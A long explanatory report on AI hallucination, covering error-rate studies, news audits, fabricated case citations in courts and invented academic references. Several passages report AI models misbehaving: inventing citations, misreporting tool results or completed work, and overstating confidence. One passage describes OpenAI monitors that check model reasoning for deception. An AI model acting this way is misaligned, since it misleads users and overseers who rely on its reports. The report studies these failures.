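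That 31.4% is based on a broad definition of hallucination. Only 157 answers, or 19.6% of the total, contradicted facts. Another 85 conflicted with what the user had asked for, and nine were inconsistent with themselves or the rest of the conversation. In one of the 85, the user asked for instructions for making amphetamine and the model gave a general description of the drug, which was unresponsive but not necessarily false. The annotators also agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

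AuthenHallu is a sample of real conversations, but it does not represent today's use. The models are from 2023. The sample includes only English conversations of exactly two exchanges, and excludes groups of prompts that mainly asked for stories or code. It also leaves out unusual requests, because it includes only the conversations closest to the centre of each topic group.

AuthenHallu directly measures how errors cluster within conversations. If errors were independent, a rate of 31.4% per answer would put at least one error in about 53% of the two-answer conversations. The actual share was 40.8%, or 163 conversations, which at that per-answer rate means 88 of them had errors in both answers. When one answer contained a hallucination, the other did too 70% of the time. Errors may cluster because some topics are harder, and because a model may build on its own earlier mistake. Either way,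 a user who has found one error has good reason to check the rest of the conversation.

Before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI used automated monitors to check the model's reasoning for deception in a large sample of real traffic from a trial. The monitors flagged 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception here includes inventing facts or citations, misreporting what a tool returned, and sounding more confident than the reasoning justified. Errors made without deception leave no sign of it in the reasoning, so the 1.6% figure is not a hallucination rate.

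The average also masked a case in which the newer model did worse. When OpenAI removed the image from questions about a chart and required a strict reply format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 answered anyway 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser formatting instructions, the rate was 54%. OpenAI attributes part of this to the model prioritizing the formatting instruction over abstaining. Few conversations involve a missing image, so the failure barely affects the average, but someone whose photograph fails to upload could easily get an invented answer.

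Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to forecast problems by replaying past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use. It removed the last reply from each conversation and had the new model write another. OpenAI forecast that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and false reports of completed work by about 30%. It describes the overall rate of fabricated facts as very low but adds that its judge for that category is less precise.

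Replaying conversations avoids unrealistic questions, but it has limits. When OpenAI used the method to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so with a forecast of 2%, the true rate could easily be 1.3% or 3%. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model, so the test can't show how the new model's mistakes would accumulate over a long exchange.

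### What the news audits counted

In answers about the news, other errors matter besides false facts. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

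The journalists judged sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact, as well as accuracy, so the 45% is not an error rate, though news reports often quoted it as one. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. The 20% is the closest figure to a response error rate, but it includes outdated information, as when ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death.

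An earlier BBC audit, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about the news. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added or ranked.

In both audits, the assistants were asked to use the broadcasters' own sources where possible. Few users make this request, and it creates more chances to misattribute something. Broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their journalism. But their journalists knew the original stories and could notice a distorted quotation that an automated grader might accept. The answers date from before GPT-5, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of current assistants.

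### When the model is right and the user is not

A test can also mislead when the model's answers are good, because the user has to ask the right question and understand the reply. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, and first released the results in 2025. Participants read one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, then named conditions that might explain it and decided what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine.

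When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The transcripts suggest that information was lost at two stages. Users often left out important symptoms, so the models named a relevant condition in only about two thirds of the conversations. Users then often left that condition out of their final answer, sometimes because the model had listed it among several others. Little of this is hallucination, since a patient can pick the wrong illness from a list that includes the right one and contains nothing false.

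A lower claim error rate would not have helped a participant who never mentioned a stiff neck. A model that asked about it might have, as might a reply that put the most urgent possibility first. The experiment shows that accuracy on a complete written case is a poor guide to what people get from a conversation. Simulated patients, which developers sometimes use instead of people, did not predict the failures either. People sometimes cite the experiment as evidence that chatbots give false medical answers most of the time, but it does not show that. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

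### Why tests and use differ

Some test questions are easier than they look because the model has already seen them. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, and found 13.8% of them online along with the correct answer. In 100 other MMLU questions, they replaced the names of key people or things with indirect descriptions. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%.

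This suggests that some of the models relied on familiar wording, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Indirect wording can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen it. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall. The paper's breakdown by subject also implies an average drop of 11.5 points instead of 7. Leaked questions matter most for tests of knowledge, where recalling an answer is enough. When a user asks about a recent event or a small local company, the model has no leaked answer to recall.

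Other questions depend on material that is not on the web, such as a contract or a company's own software. Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 questions for *RubberDuckBench* about particular lines of code, based on discussions between programmers. One question is whether it matters which of two commands a program uses to look up an entry in a table. The general answer is easy to find online, but the right answer also depends on details of that program, such as whether it ever looks up an entry that doesn't exist. On average, 20 models from 2025 or earlier made false statements in 58.3% of their responses. The projects were public, so private code could be harder. With only 15 questions, the percentage is weak evidence about programming questions in general.

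Test conditions can also differ from the product. OpenAI says it reports Astra's best score at any level of reasoning effort. It also says it ran the tests in a research environment or through its API, whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. A user on a fast default setting gets less reasoning and may not get the same tools. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set, according to Forlini. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure hallucination, but the gap shows how much the software around a model can change its score.

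### Scoring that takes fabrication seriously

In tests of professional work, partial credit can also hide errors in an average score. The best models on *RubberDuckBench* earned 68% to 69% of the points, but no model answered more than two of the 15 questions completely correctly in every trial. Mohammed and colleagues deduct more for invented information than for omissions, but a response with a false statement can still earn most of its points.

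Tests that give credit for completeness can also favour long answers. HealthBench scores replies to health questions against lists of criteria, and a longer reply has more chances to meet them. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but GPT-5.1's replies were 45% longer. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5 led by 57.7 to 50.9. The adjustment corrects for padding, but it penalises long replies equally whether or not they are accurate.

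Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' test of legal work, gives no credit for a task with a material hallucination, and this rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model meets 90% of the criteria on each task but has a material hallucination in 30% of tasks, while another meets 80% of the criteria and has one in 5% of tasks. Under ordinary scoring, the first model scores 90 and the second 80. Under Harvey LAB-AA's rule, they score 63 and 76. The second ranking would be more useful to a law firm that has to redo any memo containing an invented fact.

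Like a response error rate, the strict rule fails a whole task for one material error, so long tasks are especially hard. With a 1% chance of a material error in each of 100 independent claims, 63% of tasks would get no credit. The score also depends heavily on the grader, because a fabrication the grader misses does not lower it. The rule also counts an error that a partner would notice in seconds the same as one that could lose a case.

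### When use is safer than the test

Some tests make a system look less accurate than it is in use. GPT-5's reasoning model got 40% of SimpleQA's questions wrong with web browsing off, but ChatGPT has browsing on by default.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2's reasoning model, with browsing on, has a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. The text doesn't specify whether this is a percentage of claims or of answers, but the overall rates suggest claims. If so, a tax answer with 30 claims could still have up to a 30% chance of containing an error, though possibly a minor one.

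Search reduces a model's errors only when the product uses it, and OpenAI notes that many queries through its API do not use browsing. A customer service chatbot built on the same model as ChatGPT may therefore make more errors than ChatGPT does, unless the company that builds it supplies the documents its answers depend on.

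## Why fabricated citations keep reaching courts

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and their opponents have good reason to check them. When a citation is false, a judge may describe the error in a public ruling. This makes law an unusually good field for studying how hallucinations get past the people who are supposed to catch them. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case became famous, but lawyers and members of the public have continued to file such briefs.

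### What the main database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them written that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). The total had passed 1,200 by early April 2026 (OPB, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026) and reached 2,184 on 10 October, with 1,492 from the United States. In mid-November, Hicks (2026) put the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800 in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

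Other counts are rising too. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) listed 76 confirmed or suspected British cases in early September, and Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 eight weeks later.

The growth of Charlotin's database doesn't show exactly how many new decisions courts are issuing, because some additions are old decisions that somebody has just found. In late January 2026 it listed 912 cases, and the 50 most recent decisions spanned about two weeks, a pace of roughly 100 a month. The total had risen by about 200 in the previous month, so perhaps half of the additions were older decisions.

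The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated content, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Courts usually infer the use of AI from the errors. Only three of those 50 entries name a tool. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, that the parties dealt with privately, or that a judge ignored. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, for example, the court did not establish whether the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's own citation checker found at least two, along with several misrepresentations of real cases.

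### Who gets caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the database to study 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices and 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

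These figures describe the lawyers whom courts caught, and don't show that small firms make more errors per brief. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if every firm were equally careful. ChatGPT's share may likewise partly reflect how widely it is used. Still, a lawyer working alone has no colleague to check a brief, and may not have the research subscriptions that a large firm pays for.

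People representing themselves appeared in another 160 American cases, more than the lawyers did. Many can't afford a lawyer and use a free chatbot instead. They may not know how to look up a decision, or that they need to.

Pfefferkorn cites a review by the news site 404 Media in which lawyers blamed their fabricated citations on heavy caseloads, illness, caring for relatives, and co-counsel or staff whose work they had trusted. In many of the 114 cases, the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools could produce false results. One lawyer quoted in Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* said she knew that AI could hallucinate but not that it could invent case law. These explanations came from people facing punishment, who had a reason to present themselves as overworked or misinformed rather than careless.

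### Research tools that search real cases

Most people caught filing fabricated citations had used general chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Legal publishers sell research tools that retrieve cases from the publishers' own collections, and some have advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. They counted any answer that was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so these are not rates of invented cases. The products ran on models from 2024, and current versions may do much better.

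Newer models still make mistakes in legal work, though some of these are not hallucinations. Hicks describes a 2026 test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which models wrote briefs using real court records. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a later court had set aside, conceded points the client didn't need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A retrieval tool can supply a real case that is no longer good law or doesn't help the client.

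A lawyer may also have more reason to trust a specialist tool. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. The court accepted that the error came from relying on Bloomberg Law, a professional research service, and did not sanction the lawyer because he or she had been neither reckless nor dishonest.

### One brief, from draft to sanction

In January 2026 Richard Rollo, a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief containing fabricated quotations. The brief was part of a dispute over the advancement of legal fees before Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, describes what happened after the filing. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, adds details from Will's final ruling in November.

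| Date | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | Firm policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output | Rollo did not verify it himself |
| Before filing | A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked citations | False quotations and descriptions remained |
| 22 January | Rollo's signature certified a reasonable inquiry into the law | He signed without verifying the cited cases |
| 27 January | Opponents read the brief | They found the errors and told the court |
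| 28 January | Rollo filed a corrected brief | He removed quotation marks but kept false descriptions |
| 29 January | Rollo answered a second complaint from his opponents | He insisted that the cases supported his arguments |

Rollo was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and used it to help draft and condense arguments. Shortening a paragraph can change what it says about a case, so a citation check protects the final brief only if it comes after the last rewrite. Will later asked Rollo when he had used the tool and whether the paralegal's edits had made it into the filed version. According to Brinsa, Rollo had not rechecked the citations after his colleagues' review.

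The correction shows how someone can respond to a warning without doing the necessary check. The revised brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that a company's managers almost always have financial interests aligned with it. *Perconti* is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. In his first letter to the court, Rollo blamed an oversight in the paralegal's review. The next day he complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the judge.

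Will ruled for Rollo's clients in the underlying dispute on 2 February but left the question of the AI errors open. In July she ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why she should not sanction them. She wrote that lawyers cannot delegate their duty to check the law, so relying on a paralegal was no defence, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". Rollo and the firm apologised and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

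On 13 November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She did not require him to take an AI ethics course, because he had already completed several and led the firm's own training. Ignorance of the risk therefore cannot explain his error, though it might explain the same error by someone using a chatbot for the first time.

### Several lawyers, no reader

Dividing the work on a brief can leave everyone assuming that somebody else has read the cases. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) described how a new lawyer at a New York office used AI on a brief. The senior lawyer supervising her did not read the cited cases before asking a local lawyer, who had not prepared the brief, to sign and file it. The judge's staff found the false citations. The senior lawyer fired the new one but did not explain her own failure to check the work.

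In the case Klemchuk describes, the drafter knew that partners would review her work before filing. Lead counsel said he had not considered reading the cases part of his final review, and argued that only one of the 58 cited cases was faulty. Each may have relied on the other to check the citations.

Suppose three lawyers each read every cited case and independently catch 80% of false citations. Only 0.8% ($0.2^3$) get through. If each relies on the others to do the reading, every false citation gets through, even though all three approved the brief. Adding reviewers helps only if each has a specific task and enough time to do it.

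Local lawyers are especially at risk of being blamed for fabricated citations, because a court may require one to sign a brief written by an out-of-state firm. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers at fault for false authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was the local lawyer, who accepted responsibility even though he said he had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Sparing him seems fair, since he had little time to check. But if courts routinely excuse local lawyers who receive briefs late, firms will have less reason to send briefs early enough to be read.

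### When checking uses up the savings

AI can write a legal argument in seconds, but a lawyer still has to read the cases it cites. The time saved by using AI may disappear once the lawyer checks the output properly, which the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj calls the verification-value paradox. Suppose AI saves four hours on a brief with 58 citations, and checking each takes five minutes. Checking them all takes 4 hours and 50 minutes, so the lawyer spends 50 minutes more than they would have without AI. If the lawyer checked only 12, they would still save three hours, but any false citation among the other 46 would remain in the brief.

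Lawyers have always had to read the cases they cite, and those who find a case through research usually read at least part of it before writing about it. A lawyer who starts with an AI draft already has a finished paragraph, so reading the case feels like an extra task. A lawyer facing a deadline can skip it without leaving a visible gap in the brief.

The paradox is weaker for work that is easy to check. AI can find relevant cases for a lawyer to read, or suggest a clearer sentence that the lawyer can compare with the original. Software can also confirm in seconds that a case exists. The savings are most likely to vanish when careful reading is most of the job, as when a lawyer has to describe what a court decided.

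Clients may make checking harder by expecting AI to lower their bills. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* cites a survey of 657 in-house lawyers in which 59% reported no savings from their outside firms' use of AI, and 61% planned to press for changes in pricing or delivery. A firm that promises a lower price in advance has less paid time for checking. The survey doesn't show that this pressure has caused false citations.

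### Who bears the cost of an error

An American lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, so the court holds the signer responsible. The company that made the AI tool did not sign the filing and is not before the court, so a sanction against the lawyer does not directly penalize the company, though it can lose customers or reputation. Pfefferkorn argues that vendors should therefore stop overselling their products and hiding their shortcomings.

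Much of the harm from a fabricated citation falls on people other than the lawyer who files it. In one Israeli case, the court dismissed a claim after the claimant's lawyer cited a fabricated decision. In another, the winning side could not recover its legal costs. Opponents and judges also spend time looking for cases that don't exist. A lawyer who counted only the personal risk would therefore check too little under the general rule for deciding when to check.

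There is still a good reason to hold the signer responsible. The vendor doesn't know which answers will end up in a brief, and the lawyer can read the cited decision before filing. Making vendors partly liable might improve their tools and their advertising, but lawyers would still need to read the decisions they cite.

### From invented cases to misdescribed ones

A language model can hallucinate by inventing a case or by misdescribing a real one. An invented case is easy to expose because nobody can find it, but a misdescribed case has a correct name and reference, so an opponent or judge has to read the decision and compare it with the brief to catch the error.

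Invented cases were still common in Charlotin's data from early 2026. Of the 50 newest entries in late January, 47 involved at least one fabricated case, and 24 involved false quotations or misrepresentations of real material. Misdescriptions of real cases will probably become relatively more common as tools search real databases and lawyers confirm that cases exist.

This sample probably understates misdescription because courts miss more of it. Even in *Leiske*, where the opponents were looking for errors, Rollo kept defending his descriptions after the false quotations were discovered. Courts are also unlikely to comment on slightly overstated descriptions, which lawyers wrote long before AI. Misdescription may therefore be growing faster than the recorded cases suggest, but those cases can't establish that.

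### Certificates and firm policies

Courts and bar associations in 38 states have adopted rules or guidance on lawyers' use of AI, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. They disagree on whether lawyers should have to disclose that use. The federal court for northern Texas requires a statement on the first page of any AI-assisted filing, while New York's state court system discourages such requirements.

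A certificate on the use of generative AI can remind people to check their citations, particularly those who don't know that chatbots invent cases. The Delaware Court of Chancery's 2025 *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* imposed one on a man who had represented himself and filed false citations. A certificate adds less for lawyers, because their signature already certifies the legal argument. Pfefferkorn favours mandatory declarations and training, but expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and file false citations anyway.

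If nearly everyone uses AI for something, disclosing that AI assisted with a filing does little to help a judge decide which citations need checking. A statement naming the person who read each cited case after the final edit would be more useful. It would take longer to prepare, but it would show when several people had approved a brief without any of them checking its citations.

Firm policies have the same weakness when they require review without saying who must do what. Klemchuk reports that the firm in the 58-citation case had once required approval from its IT department and leadership before a lawyer used AI in a brief. By the time of the error, its policy required only that the lawyer review the output meticulously. Requiring approval might have slowed risky uses, but the people approving the tool would not necessarily have checked the brief.

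Richards, Layton & Finger had a review policy and had trained more than 200 employees before Rollo filed. Brinsa reports that Will treated these precautions as exceptional circumstances that relieved the firm of joint responsibility. Her decision gives other firms a reason to adopt policies and training. It could also reward firms that adopt policies without enforcing them, unless judges ask about enforcement, as Will did when she ordered Richards, Layton & Finger to describe its procedures.

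### What a citation checker can catch

Automatic checkers are the most promising remedy for invented cases. Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a free tool on its website CourtListener that looks up one citation at a time. A version for developers checks all the citations in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million. A lawyer or court clerk could then look into any the program doesn't find, some of which may be real because no collection is complete.

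Checking whether every cited case exists would have flagged 47 of the 50 recent entries, and would catch most others if those entries are typical. Courts could run this check automatically whenever someone files a brief, which would also help people without lawyers. A warning before submission would be better, because the person could correct the citation without wasting anyone else's time.

The check would not establish that a brief is sound. Hicks recommends reading carefully to find misdescribed cases, and using a citator to find cases that are no longer good law. A citator tracks how later courts have treated a decision. Commercial citators require a subscription, and Free Law Project is still building a free one. Finding a concession that damages the client takes a lawyer who knows the case.

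A program could also test whether quoted words appear in the decision. That would expose a fabricated quotation, but it would have missed the false descriptions in Rollo's corrected brief, because he had deleted the quotation marks.

### Do sanctions deter?

Penalties vary widely. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to OPB. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a judge who removed a California lawyer from a case after three faulty filings and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 in costs. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge, declined to sanction a lawyer who appreciated the seriousness of his mistake, but warned him that another could lead to punishment.

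Large fines are unusual. Of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's late-January data, 21 record a warning and only five record an order to pay a penalty or costs. Courts warned 16 of the 28 people who represented themselves but only five of the 21 lawyers. Some of the other lawyers faced referral to a disciplinary body, and several cases were still unresolved.

A modest fine may not outweigh the time saved by skipping the checks. If a lawyer's time is worth $400 an hour, reading the 58 cases in the earlier example costs about $1,930. On money alone, avoiding a $2,500 fine justifies that work only if the chance of being fined is above 77%. For a $109,700 penalty, the threshold is about 1.8%. This calculation leaves out the lawyer's duty to the client and the damage to the lawyer's reputation, which may matter more than the fine. It also assumes that the lawyer knows about the risk, and many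 say they didn't know.

Some lawyers cite fake cases again even after being caught. Masnick describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case in the database, including one with four in 30 days. The rest appeared only once, and a few repeat offenders are not enough to show how sanctions affect lawyers in general.

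Harsh penalties can also give lawyers a reason to hide what happened. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that its fabricated quotations came from AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Treating prompt, honest corrections more leniently, as Choe-Groves did, reduces this incentive.

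OPB observes that an earlier punishment of lawyers for such errors doesn't seem to have had much effect as a cautionary tale. The growing number of cases is consistent with that view, but doesn't prove it. The number of recorded decisions depends on four things:

$$D = N \times h \times c \times w,$$

where $N$ is the number of filings written with AI, $h$ is the share of these with a false citation, $c$ is the share of false filings that somebody catches, and $w$ is the share of those that lead to a written decision. Sanctions are meant to reduce $h$, but the database records only $D$.

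The number of court decisions about false citations could rise even if deterrence is working. As a hypothetical example, suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 2% contain a false citation. If someone catches half of these and judges issue decisions on 40% of those caught, there are 400 decisions. The next year, AI-assisted filings triple, the share with false citations halves to 1%, and detection rises to 60%. If judges still issue decisions on 40% of those caught, the number of decisions rises to 720.

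The use of AI in court has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that the share of examined complaints in Santa Clara County with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar share for San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases. More people are also going to court without a lawyer. *Pro Se Automation* found that their share of federal civil filings, excluding those by prisoners, rose from a long-standing rate of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. A person filing a first lawsuit may never have heard of the fines that judges impose on lawyers.

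None of this gives a reliable value for $N$. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text reduced detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. The Stanford team calibrated its detectors on filings with known hallucinations to get a more cautious estimate. But filings by lawyers who use AI carefully also belong in the denominator, and they may not resemble the filings used for calibration. The Stanford study also examined complaints, which open a lawsuit and usually cite far fewer cases than later briefs.

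Courts could measure part of the problem without detecting AI use. They could draw a random sample of briefs from each year since 2022, run every citation through a checker, and have a person search for any the checker couldn't find. This would show whether the share of briefs citing nonexistent cases was rising or falling. Lawyers could also read the cited decisions in a smaller sample to track how often briefs misdescribe them. To estimate the effect of sanctions, researchers would still need to compare courts that punish false citations with otherwise similar courts that mostly issue warnings.

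## How errors spread through publications, software and the web

In court, an opponent usually has a reason to look up a fabricated citation. Few people have as strong a reason to check papers, software and web pages, so false statements there can last long enough for people and programs to rely on them.

Suppose a chatbot invents a reference and a researcher puts it in a paper. An academic search engine indexes the paper's reference list and creates an entry for the invented work. A second researcher finds the entry and cites it. A chatbot with web access then cites the work to another user and links to both papers. Both papers are real, so the invented work looks better supported than when the first chatbot made it up.

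Only some of these steps have direct evidence behind them:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Authors publish references that a model invented | Observed in large numbers |
| Moderators and reviewers miss them | Observed |
| Academic search engines list them | Observed |
| Other authors copy them | Likely, but two models may also invent the same reference independently |
| Chatbots repeat false web pages and cite them | Observed for false news stories |
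| Chatbots cite real papers as evidence for invented works | Plausible |
| New models learn the errors from published text | Plausible |

### Counting invented references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the biomedical archive PubMed Central and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers shared before peer review). The researchers looked up each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works never match, for example because software misreads the title, so they used the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to December, these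 collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

Topaz and colleagues used a stricter test in a *Lancet* study summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). They checked 97.1 million biomedical references with identifiers, and called a reference fabricated only if its identifier didn't match the cited work and its title was missing from the major databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

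Both audits cover PubMed Central but give very different rates for it. At an average of 51 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' figure equals about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 in late 2025, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. The *Lancet* figure is probably too low because it leaves out references without an identifier. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if real works have become harder to match since 2022, perhaps because authors cite more papers that are too new for the databases. Both audits show a steep rise, which is more certain than either figure.

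Invented references also appear in papers accepted by leading AI conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, each already evaluated by at least three reviewers. Its program flagged references it could not find online, and a person then examined them. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 confirmed cases from just over 50 papers, or about 1% of the papers scanned. One reference names its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others".

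*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that roughly one in 20 NeurIPS 2025 papers contains at least two likely hallucinated references, which is more than GPTZero reported. The two results are compatible because GPTZero published only examples that a person had confirmed, and says it found hundreds more. The problem has also grown at language technology conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three such conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one.

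### When the checker is wrong

Faulty citation-checking software can make real references look invented. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter (2026) withdrew that result in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, a corrected version published in November. The original program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text broke valid identifiers. When İlter used the papers' source files instead, only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) turned out to be fabricated.

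The new program also missed most of those 13 fabrications on its first pass. It picked out 49 candidates, of which only five were fabrications, and classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. Nine of the 13 combined parts of real publications with invented authors or a changed title, and two of those nine had the correct identifier for the work they distorted.

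Badalova and Mayr tested five publicly available citation checkers on 71 real references and 33 faulty ones. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the real ones. At those rates, a batch of 1,000 references, four of them invented, would produce about four correct warnings and 500 false ones. The test used only three documents, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Commercial chatbot models such as GPT-5.2 are not a reliable substitute, since they flag nearly half of all legitimate citations as hallucinated, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

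RefChecker also produced the estimate of one NeurIPS paper in 20. Russinovich and colleagues ignored ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong year, and ran a second web search on doubtful cases. These steps should have removed many false alarms, but the estimate is still less certain than GPTZero's list of confirmed cases.

### How an invented reference gets cited again

Researchers often copy references without opening the works. In a survey of 97 researchers for *GhostCite* (2026), 41.5% said they copied ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. Even careful authors can miss a false reference. Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a near miss gave him the idea for it. A chatbot had added a false reference to a commentary he was polishing, he missed it when he checked the citations,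 and a journal editor caught it.

Later checks remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who reject papers for other reasons and don't systematically check references. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

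Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that other papers cite but nobody can find, which makes invented references harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so their audit tends to miss the invented references that have spread furthest.

Maiberg (2026), in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, describes invented researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen who keep appearing in academic publications. Recurring names don't prove copying, because models can repeatedly generate the same plausible names when inventing authors.

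Hallucinated references can also credit real scholars with work they never did. Zhao and colleagues found that these scholars tend to be already prominent, with 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references.

### What publishers and conferences have done

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, arXiv will accept an author's papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first, according to Tay. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, Times Higher Education reported in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). A reference credited to "John Doe and Jane Smith" would probably count as incontrovertible evidence, but one with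 a real title and two wrong authors might not.

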